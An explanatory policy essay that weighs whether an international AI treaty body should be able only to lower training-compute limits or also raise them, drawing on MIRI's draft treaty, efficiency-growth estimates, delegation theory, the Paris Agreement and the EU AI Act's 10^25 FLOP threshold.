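# Whether a Treaty Body May Only Lower International AI Compute Limits or Also Raise Them

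## What compute limits are and why they need revising

A compute limit is the maximum amount of computation that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for an international treaty would use such a limit to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would also give a treaty body (an international council or technical agency) some power to change the limit later. Whether that body should be able only to lower the limit or also to raise it depends partly on what the limit measures and how quickly the significance of a fixed limit changes.

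Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output fits a large body of data. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a whole run is the model's training compute. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, performs just under 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years.

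### The limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on limits of this kind. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China, and it bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the additional training of an existing model, so that developers cannot keep improving their large pre-treaty models without limit. People may go on using those models as they are.

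These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars. The limit would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and was close to the frontier when MIRI made the comparison, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

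MIRI would rather cap capability directly, but a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate training compute accurately before the run begins, and inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring the chips. Training compute also correlates closely with the cost of a run and roughly with the capability of the resulting model.

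The weak point of compute limits is that training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do. Scaling laws, which are regularities found by researchers, link training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A company can use them to forecast a large model's loss from small experiments. MIRI gives two reasons why a treaty cannot rely on these laws. First, a loss figure has no meaning until someone ties it to real-world abilities, which is notoriously hard. Second, the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving quickly.

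The 10^24 limit is a cautious guess rather than a calculated danger threshold. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research, and MIRI argues that the limit should therefore be conservative, just as a driver in fog should brake when he knows there is a cliff ahead. Staying below the frontier also made sense because models already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. The 10^22 line has a more practical basis, as it is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary users will not cross it by accident. MIRI openly describes the two numbers as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty starts, and that 10^22 is too little even if some illicit research continues afterwards.

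A limit chosen this way can be too high, in which case the halt fails, or too low, in which case the world gives up a great deal of useful AI, as MIRI concedes, and someone will press to loosen it. Even a threshold ten times higher than MIRI's has drawn an objection. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a safety cutoff at 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. The draft treaty would ban outright anything above 10^24 FLOP.

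### How a fixed limit loosens

Even a cap set at the right level would become too high as algorithmic efficiency grows, because developers could get more capability from the same amount of computation. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year and the treaty fixes the cap at C, then after t years a developer at the cap can build what would have taken C × g^t at the start. To hold capability constant, the treaty body would have to cut the cap to C / g^t.

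MIRI's papers use g = 3, based on work published in 2024, though MIRI notes that the trend in more recent data appears much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6. The two rates give the following results for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the start | What the cap permits, in starting-year FLOP (g = 3) | The same (g = 6) | Cap that would hold capability constant (g = 3) | The same (g = 6) |
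|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

The ban line starts a hundred times higher than the monitoring line. To hold capability level, the ban line must fall by a factor of g each year, which brings it down to the monitoring line's starting value of 10^22 after ln 100 / ln g years. That is about 4.2 years at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6. Unless the body has also lowered the monitoring line by then, there is no longer a middle tier of approved and monitored runs.

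At g = 3, a treaty body that leaves the cap unchanged for two years has in effect loosened it ninefold. Cutting the cap to a third each year would only keep it as strict as it was. Some of the loosening will also happen before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagines happening one to two years after the agreement is proposed. A model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the 10^24 cap after about 15 months at threefold annual growth, or about nine months at sixfold, so such models might well be legal to train on the treaty's first day.

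Recent disclosures from Anthropic, a leading developer, suggest that the drift is large. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, shared internal data on model training in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan argues against treating training compute as a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

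A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today is a hundred times above the draft's ban line of 10^24. By the same calculation, it would fall below an unchanged cap in 4.2 years at g = 3 and in 2.6 at g = 6. A day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure really bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers most of the year's Claude models but leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Sacks associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP. From that starting point, reaching 10^24 would take 6.3 years at g = 3 or 3.9 at g = 6, so the disagreement about today's models moves the date by a year or two.

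Part of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the compute used for it comes out of a developer's allowance, though it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether it takes up much of that allowance.

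### How firm the growth rate is

The estimates of g are uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which means no gain and no need to cut the cap, to 50, which would require cutting it a hundredfold in 14 months. They also assume that efficiency grows at the same rate for small and large runs, because they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this may be false because many innovations help little or even do harm in small runs and help more as training compute increases. If so, a cap of 10^24 would loosen more slowly than data from much larger frontier runs suggest, and the 10^22 line more slowly still. A treaty body that applied one rate at every level would then cut the lower line too much.

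A treaty could also change g. Past rates were measured while thousands of people worked freely on better algorithms, whereas the MIRI draft restricts that research and allows monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. If the restrictions held completely, g would fall to 1 and the cap could stay where it was. But Scher and colleagues do not count on progress being smooth. They point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If an advance that large were leaked or discovered illicitly, the cap would need a sudden cut. Other plans for slowing AI leave research open. Under Plan A, which the LessWrong commenters were discussing, developers must share algorithmic advances publicly, so a cap would have to change as fast as open research improved algorithms.

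The treaty body cannot keep lowering the limits indefinitely either. The monitoring line loosens along with the ban line, and to hold it steady for 4.2 years at g = 3, the treaty body would have to lower it from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP. One H100 at full speed needs 117 days to perform 10^22 operations but only 28 hours to perform 10^20. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could cross the lowered line in about four days to two weeks. The line was originally set at 10^22 because ordinary users would never reach it, and that would no longer be true. Scher and colleagues see the same problem with chip clusters, since the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks threefold a year at the same rate of progress. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it wrong to try. This is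 their main argument for restricting research as well as compute, and it also puts a practical limit on how far the treaty body can lower the line.

### Adjustment, exemption and amendment

"Loosening" a compute treaty may mean different things. The treaty body might lower the 10^24 FLOP cap to 10^23 or raise it to 10^25, and either figure would apply to everyone. Such a change is an adjustment if it binds the parties without fresh ratification. Changing how inspectors count FLOP can have the same effect without changing the cap. The MIRI draft uses the higher of two totals, one counting operations as they are and the other converting them to a standard 16-bit format. A more lenient rule would allow larger runs under the same cap.

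An exemption leaves the cap in place and lets a named use exceed it. A consortium of hospitals might get permission to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the same run for a general chatbot would still be a violation. The MIRI draft suggests exemptions, which it calls carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption can be much narrower than a higher cap, but someone has to decide who qualifies and verify that the model is used only for the stated purpose.

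Lifting the ban is a larger step than either because it ends the prohibition itself. The MIRI draft provides for it only once the dangers that motivated the halt have receded. An amendment changes the treaty's text, and states must accept it under the treaty's amendment rule. It can make any of the changes above and many others, such as replacing FLOP with another measure. In the MIRI draft, the technical body may update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the governing council, but fundamental changes need an amendment.

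There are three positions on these powers. Under lower-only authority, the treaty body may reduce a limit but not raise it or grant exemptions. Two-way authority lets the body raise or lower a limit by the same procedure, as knowledge of the risks improves. An asymmetric procedure allows both but makes lowering a limit faster or easier than raising it.

All three let the body lower the limit to offset rising efficiency. They differ on what happens when a limit proves stricter than necessary, whether because the first guess was too cautious, the body cut too far, or safety research has made larger runs acceptable.

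Even if a treaty body may only lower the compute limit, member states can still raise it, say from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, by amending the treaty. How hard that is depends on the treaty. In the MIRI draft, an amendment needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so those two governments could raise the limit as soon as both agreed. If an amendment needed approval from a hundred national legislatures, the same change could take years, and a lower-only rule would be much more restrictive.

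## The case for letting the body only lower limits

A treaty body can err by cutting a compute limit too far or by raising it too early. The case for letting the body only lower limits begins with the argument that raising a limit too early is harder to repair.

### Which mistakes the world can undo

A needless cut is easier to reverse than a mistaken increase. If the body cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the cut proves needless, the states can restore the old limit and developers can start the runs they had put off. If the body instead raises the limit to 10^25 and a developer trains a dangerous model, lowering the limit again does not remove the model. The developer can delete its own copy, but the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) fit on portable storage, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The methods behind the model also spread as researchers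 talk and change jobs.

Whoever holds a leaked copy of a model can develop it further in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, but that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. At full speed, those 100 chips perform 10^23 FLOP, the whole post-training allowance in the MIRI draft, in about 12 days. If the body raised a limit and then lowered it again after a leak, inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a container.

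Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner deciding whether to permanently develop a wild area, who will later know more about what the area is worth. They showed that the expected benefits of developing now must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to act on the later information. This holds even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

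A small example applies the argument to compute. Suppose a higher limit brings benefits of 10 units in each of two periods if larger runs are safe, and a single loss of 100 if they are not. There is a 10% chance that they are unsafe, and researchers will know by the second period. Raising the limit at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting, and raising it only if larger runs prove safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Raising the limit now is therefore better than never raising it, but waiting is better still.

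Waiting yields the 9 units only if somebody can raise the limit in the second period. If the treaty body cannot raise it and the states do so only with probability a, waiting is worth 9a, which is less than 8 once a drops below about 0.89. A two-way body with sound judgement would also wait, and would get the full 9. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence before a raise, but it justifies taking the power away from the body only if one also expects the body to use it badly.

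Restrictions can also be irreversible, which complicates the case. *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (Charles Kolstad, 1996) examines this problem in climate policy. Early cuts limit the build-up of greenhouse gases, which stay in the air for a long time, but companies cannot recover the money they put into pollution control if warming turns out to be mild. In Kolstad's numerical model, this sunk investment mattered more, which favoured waiting.

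Some of what a compute limit destroys can be rebuilt quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such a treaty might be relaxed. Research teams and chip factories would take longer to replace. People who die while a treatment is delayed are a permanent loss, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and supports building the means to restrain AI, counts delay for people alive today among the real downsides of restraint. Some of the blocked models would have been harmless, since a model can use a great deal of compute and still pose little risk, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

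Restoring an old limit after algorithms have improved permits more effective training compute than the limit originally did. Carlsmith warns of "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a restriction and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the body cuts the limit to keep pace for four years, returning to the original limit permits an 81-fold jump in effective training compute. A mistaken cut is easy to reverse in its first months but becomes harder to reverse over time.

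The weight of Kolstad's point depends on how serious the risk of catastrophe is. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who accepts a figure like that will think the risk outweighs any sunk investment, but for someone who thinks the danger is remote, years of lost medical progress and economic growth may well be the larger irreversible harm.

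### Pressure on a body that can raise limits

Companies that could earn billions from larger models would have a strong interest in the decisions of any body that could permit them, much as chip companies have had in export controls. Finke expects them to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets for a higher limit, whether or not that serves the condition's purpose. They can also try again every year, and need to succeed only once to get the limit raised.

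If, for illustration, the body has a 1% chance each year of raising the limit when it should not, the chance of at least one wrongful raise over 20 years is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Twenty years is the period for which ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence. A yearly chance of 2% gives 33%, and 0.1% gives 2%. Wrongful refusals do not add up in the same way, because the body can correct one at its next meeting, ending the loss.

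The 1% figure is invented, and the formula is only right if the risk is the same and independent each year. If a body has resisted pressure for a decade, that is some evidence that it is hard to sway, so its later risk may be lower. Also, not every wrongful raise would lead to catastrophe. If one in ten did, the 18% chance of a wrongful raise would mean a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, which is still very high if the catastrophe is extinction.

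In the earlier example, if the loss from unsafe runs is 1,000 units instead of 100, raising the limit at once is worth −82. A two-way body that gives in to pressure and raises the limit at once with probability k, and otherwise waits for evidence, is worth 9 − 91k. If states under a lower-only rule approve a justified raise only half the time and never approve a bad one, that rule is worth 4.5. The lower-only rule is therefore better when k exceeds about 5%.

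The assumption that states never approve a bad raise is optimistic, because lobbyists will turn to national governments if the treaty body cannot raise the limit. But they must win over more than one government, which protects the limit. Under the MIRI draft, winning over the United States but not China would not be enough.

A lower-only rule also does not protect against a body that does nothing, because an unchanged limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Developers who cannot ask for a higher limit can still ask the body to postpone the next cut, which seems much more harmless. To prevent this, the treaty would need to schedule cuts that take effect unless someone stops them.

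### Binding an agent whose bias is known

Economists who study delegation ask how much freedom a principal (here, the states) should give an agent (the treaty body) that knows more but has different aims. If the states can predict which way the body will be biased, limiting its discretion only in that direction can work better than giving it complete freedom or a fixed instruction.

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos proved a result of this kind in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They considered a person who expects to be tempted to overspend later, but who will also learn about real needs, such as a medical bill. A fixed budget prevents the person from using that knowledge, and free choice leads to overspending. The best rule is a minimum level of saving with free choice above it, provided that F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ) rises with θ up to the point where the minimum starts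 to bind. Here θ is the strength of the need, F is its distribution, f is its density, and β, which is less than 1, is the weight the tempted self gives the future. Roughly, the density must not fall too sharply.

Amador and Kyle Bagwell applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (2013). A government knows better than its trading partners how badly its industries need protection, but it favours high tariffs because it ignores the harm they do abroad. Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which the best trade agreement sets a maximum tariff and lets each government set a lower one.

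A compute limit fits the pattern if the body leans towards raising it. In a simple model, possible limits lie on a logarithmic scale from 0 (10^23 FLOP) to 1 (10^25 FLOP), the ideal limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on it, and the states' loss is the square of the chosen limit's distance from the ideal. Only the body knows the ideal, and it always wants a limit 0.3 higher, or about four times the ideal amount of compute. The states' average loss is 0.090 if the body chooses freely and 0.083 if the limit is fixed at 10^24 FLOP. The best ceiling is at 0.7, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and letting the body choose freely below it reduces the average loss to 0.054. In a single decision, a lower-only rule amounts to a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. The average loss is then 0.069, which is higher than under the best ceiling but lower than under complete freedom or a fixed limit.

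This ranking depends on the size of the bias. If the body wants limits only 2.5 times too high, the loss is 0.040 under complete freedom and 0.056 under the ceiling at 10^24, so the states would do better to give the body complete freedom. The two rules do equally well at a bias of about 3.2 times. The example also treats a limit that is too high as no worse than one that is too low by the same distance. Anyone persuaded by the irreversibility argument would give more weight to limits that are too high, which would lower the best ceiling.

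A treaty body meets some of the theory's assumptions better than others. It would have inspection records and test results that most governments lack. The states could hardly pay it for good decisions or fine it for bad ones, which fits models that rule out payments. The direction of its bias is less certain. Finke points out that some actors may spend resources on keeping the treaty in force even after safe development becomes possible. A state that trails in AI could be one of them, and an inspectorate might be reluctant to reduce its own role. If the states cannot tell which way the body will lean, the argument for limiting its discretion in only one direction fails.

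Delegation theory supports lower-only authority less well than it supports a fixed ceiling that only the states can lift, beneath which the body may move the limit in either direction. The minimum-savings rule and the tariff cap both let the agent move either way within the permitted range. A government that lowers its tariff, for example, may raise it back to the cap. Under lower-only authority, every cut becomes the new ceiling, so a body that cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP because of a false alarm could not return to 10^24, and might hesitate to cut in the first place.

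### Who should decide on a higher limit

Even a body with perfect judgement might be the wrong one to decide whether to raise a limit. Raising a limit means accepting some risk of catastrophe in return for benefits, and that risk falls on everyone, including people in countries outside the treaty. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special standing to decide how much is acceptable. Finke observes that an expert council and the member states might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently, or might differ in how cautious they are. States would then feel that the council had taken a sovereign decision from them.

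Finke recommends that a new organisation spend five years drafting the conditions for relaxing the treaty, and that the states then have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone because it guards against conditions that are too lax or too strict.

Carlsmith argues that many forms of international restraint concentrate power over AI, especially when they leave room for approved development. A body that can only lower limits has fewer favours to hand out than one that can also let a chosen developer go ahead. Carlsmith still thinks a restraint regime should probably leave room for safe work, and accepts some of this danger to allow it.

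States choose how strict the treaty is when they sign it, and a cut that only offsets better algorithms preserves that choice. This answers the objection that cutting a limit is also a political choice because it takes useful AI away from people, but only for cuts that hold capability constant. A body that cuts further makes the treaty stricter than the one the states accepted, so a consistent version of the argument would also restrict the body's power to lower limits.

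### What published proposals allow

Arguments for a lower-only rule are easier to find than a draft treaty that adopts one. The closest wording is in an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which calls for international compute thresholds "with a procedure to lower these over time" as algorithms improve. The letter does not mention raising the thresholds, but it is a short list of aims, so the omission does not amount to a prohibition.

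Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has worked on several of the other proposals. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes letting an international consortium update the danger thresholds to reflect new techniques and other developments. This reason supports lowering the thresholds, but the paper does not limit the consortium to lowering them. It also exempts the consortium's own research from the cap.

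*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and several co-authors (2024), is stricter in purpose than MIRI's proposal but sets looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in its April 2025 edition as a ban above 10^27 FLOP and a licence requirement from 10^25, so its ban starts a thousand times higher than MIRI's. After a twenty-year halt and the building of stable international institutions, the plan moves on to developing transformative AI under human control, which requires that somebody be able to relax the rules.

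ControlAI's later papers concern national regulators. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, proposed an AI Safety Board of experts that would define the key thresholds, with training licences starting at 10^25 FLOP. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for use in any country, gives its board the same task. Neither document bars the board from setting higher thresholds. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for an outright prohibition on the ground that no method of controlling superintelligence is in sight, and does not set out a rule for revising limits.

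The campaign group PauseAI instead proposes a fixed threshold with exemptions. PauseAI (2024) would allow general models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP only if their safety can be guaranteed, with an international agency approving large runs case by case. If nobody ever solves the problem of controlling such systems, PauseAI would never allow them. PauseAI (2025) keeps this arrangement and also covers any general model that developers expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, whatever its training compute. The rule therefore still covers a model expected to pass that score with less compute because of better algorithms, even though PauseAI has no procedure for lowering the FLOP threshold.

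Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI's regulatory papers propose that the body may only lower limits. The MIRI draft does not either, since its thresholds can be updated and it provides for ending the halt. The closest principled position is that humanity should never build certain systems. Finke attributes this view to Aguirre (2023), who calls for hard limits on training compute, and infers that it leaves no room for a condition under which the limits would be relaxed.

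### The Paris Agreement and the problem of exit

The closest legal parallel to a lower-only rule is in the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which states set their own greenhouse gas emissions targets. Article 4(3) provides that each new target "will represent a progression beyond" the last one. Article 4(11) lets a party adjust its existing target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Neither article mentions weakening a target.

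In 2017 the Trump administration considered staying in the Paris Agreement with a weaker target than President Obama had set. White House lawyers worried that Article 4(11) permitted only stronger targets, and that staying in while weakening the target would help opponents challenge the administration's climate policy in court. Susan Biniaz, who had been the State Department's chief climate lawyer during the negotiations, argued that the article encourages stronger targets without forbidding weaker ones. The legal scholars Lavanya Rajamani and Jutta Brunnée replied in *The Legality of Downgrading Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2017) that weakening a target is hard to reconcile with the agreement's terms and purpose. No court settled the matter, and on 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave.

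Finke recounts that under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, the United States had to wait until three years after the agreement took effect to give a year's notice of withdrawal. It left, soon rejoined, and four years later gave notice again. This illustrates the main objection to a one-way rule, that a government that cannot loosen its obligation may drop it altogether. Leaving a compute treaty would be a drastic step, because a state that left to train at 2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the permitted 10^24 would face no limit and no inspectors.

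The American case is weak evidence that the one-way rule caused the exit. Trump had campaigned against the whole agreement, and on Biniaz's reading he could have stayed and weakened the target. The agreement also has no penalty for missing a target, so a reluctant government could more easily miss its target than leave. Many parties have missed other obligations while remaining in the agreement. Finke notes that new targets were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. A compute treaty differs in that all members share one limit, and a single violation could be catastrophic.

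Defenders of lower-only authority can answer that a state that finds the limits too strict can seek an amendment instead of leaving. They can add that states could still leave if the body could also raise limits, whether they had lost a vote to raise a limit or a vote to keep it. Worse, states could threaten to leave in order to pressure the body into raising limits. These are good answers for a treaty that a few governments can amend quickly, but poor ones where a single holdout can block an amendment for years, because the threat to leave is then credible and nobody has the power to offer a compromise.

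Drafters could try to prevent withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke suggests that an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one. But legal bars do not physically stop a great power from leaving. Finke warns that a treaty that leaves its members too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and therefore recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. Finke would omit that clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI. As long as one could, members of a lower-only treaty will want a quick way to respond, and if they have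 neither fast amendment nor lawful exit, their remaining option is to violate the treaty secretly.

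## The case for letting the body move limits both ways

If the treaty body can raise compute limits as well as lower them, a government that finds a limit too strict can try to persuade the body to raise it instead of seeking an amendment, leaving the treaty or cheating. Several published drafts give the body this power, though they differ on who decides and what evidence is required.

### Who may raise the limit, and on what condition

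Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil included the power to move limits both ways in their *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Their draft bans models above a "Moratorium Threshold" that starts at 10^24 FLOP, and regulates models above a "Danger Threshold" that starts at 10^21 FLOP. The member states would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year. The review clause gives only a reason to lower it, which is that dangerous systems will need less computation as algorithms improve. But the states also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. The draft does not define compelling evidence or set voting rules for the agency. The agency would also research how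 to control very powerful AI, so it might have to judge its own work.

Aguirre's position has changed since the 2023 essay that Finke read as leaving no room for relaxing the limits. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, the latter being roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. An international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the limit if that seemed safe and advisable, and Aguirre suggests requiring something like provable safety guarantees. But Aguirre would also prohibit any model above the caps until there is an international agreement to lift them, so it is unclear whether the agency could raise the limit alone. In the main text, *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre leaves open whether humanity should one day build a controllable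 AI with general human-level abilities, but wants deep scientific understanding and a worldwide discussion first.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise a compute threshold and decide how to count compute. Crossing the threshold would lead to audits, and governments would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Raising the threshold would therefore mean fewer audits, which is a smaller step than permitting runs that a treaty had banned. The paper does not include a rule for settling disagreements between the institutes of rival states.

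The standard of evidence for raising the limit matters as much as the power to raise it. If a body may raise the limit only on proof of safety, then in practice it can only lower the limit until someone can supply that proof. A body with no stated condition could raise the limit whenever it had the votes.

### How many votes a higher limit needs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed voting rules. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's draft has the same 10^24 and 10^22 thresholds as the MIRI draft but different institutions. Its 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat, proposes changes to the thresholds. The council tries to reach consensus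 for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of the members "present and voting".

The council needs two thirds of its 15 members, or ten, to hold a vote. If only ten attend, six votes are a majority and could raise the limit for everyone. All six could come from elected members, because the permanent members have no veto. Abstentions could reduce the number further, because under the usual United Nations practice, members who abstain do not count as voting. If four of the ten abstained, a vote of four to two would be enough.

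The council can also exempt a particular activity, but only by a two-thirds majority. The wording suggests two thirds of the whole council, though it could also mean two thirds of those present. Either way, an exemption needs more votes than a general increase.

| Members present and voting | Votes to raise the limit for everyone | Votes for one exemption (two thirds of all 15) | Votes for one exemption (two thirds of those present) |
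|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Letting a group of hospitals train a single diagnostic model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would thus take more votes than letting everyone train anything up to 10^25 FLOP. The Director-General must also consider the exempted activity safe, but the draft sets no such test for a general increase. This seems backwards, because an exemption permits only certain runs under supervision, while a higher limit permits every run below it. Drafters could correct this by also requiring at least two thirds of the whole council to approve a general increase.

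Six votes would be enough only if at least four members were absent or abstained when the council took one of its most important decisions. The Director-General is a more reliable safeguard. The council cannot raise a limit unless the Director-General proposes it, and dismissing a Director-General takes a two-thirds majority. A bare majority that wanted a higher limit would have to wait for the four-year term to end, and would then need two thirds to appoint someone more willing.

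A state that lost the vote could also argue that the increase was an amendment. The draft lets the council change definitions and methods by majority, but every party must accept a fundamental change to the purpose of an article. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 looks like an adjustment, while raising it to 10^27 would arguably end the ban. The draft does not define how large an increase would count as a fundamental change.

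### The European Union's unused power

The European Union already has a compute threshold that an executive body can raise or lower. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the wording in force on 27 July 2026, in which paragraph 3 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 on that date, so the Commission had not changed it in the Act's first two years.

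France wanted the EU's threshold for AI models with systemic risk updated before the rules began to apply in August 2025, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April 2026, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The Commission's enforcement powers began that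 August. It can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European experience is some evidence that a body with two-way authority will not raise its limit as soon as powerful governments ask, but also that it will not keep the limit up to date. The evidence is not very strong on either point, because the Commission may have been slow or may have wanted to give companies stable rules.

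The purpose of a threshold can decide which way the body moves it. The European Commission says updates should keep the EU AI Act's threshold singling out the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission, concluded that this would mean regular increases, because the compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would rise to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. Holding capability constant would instead require cutting the same threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 over those two years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, so a treaty that lets a body both raise and lower limits needs to state which aim the body should pursue.

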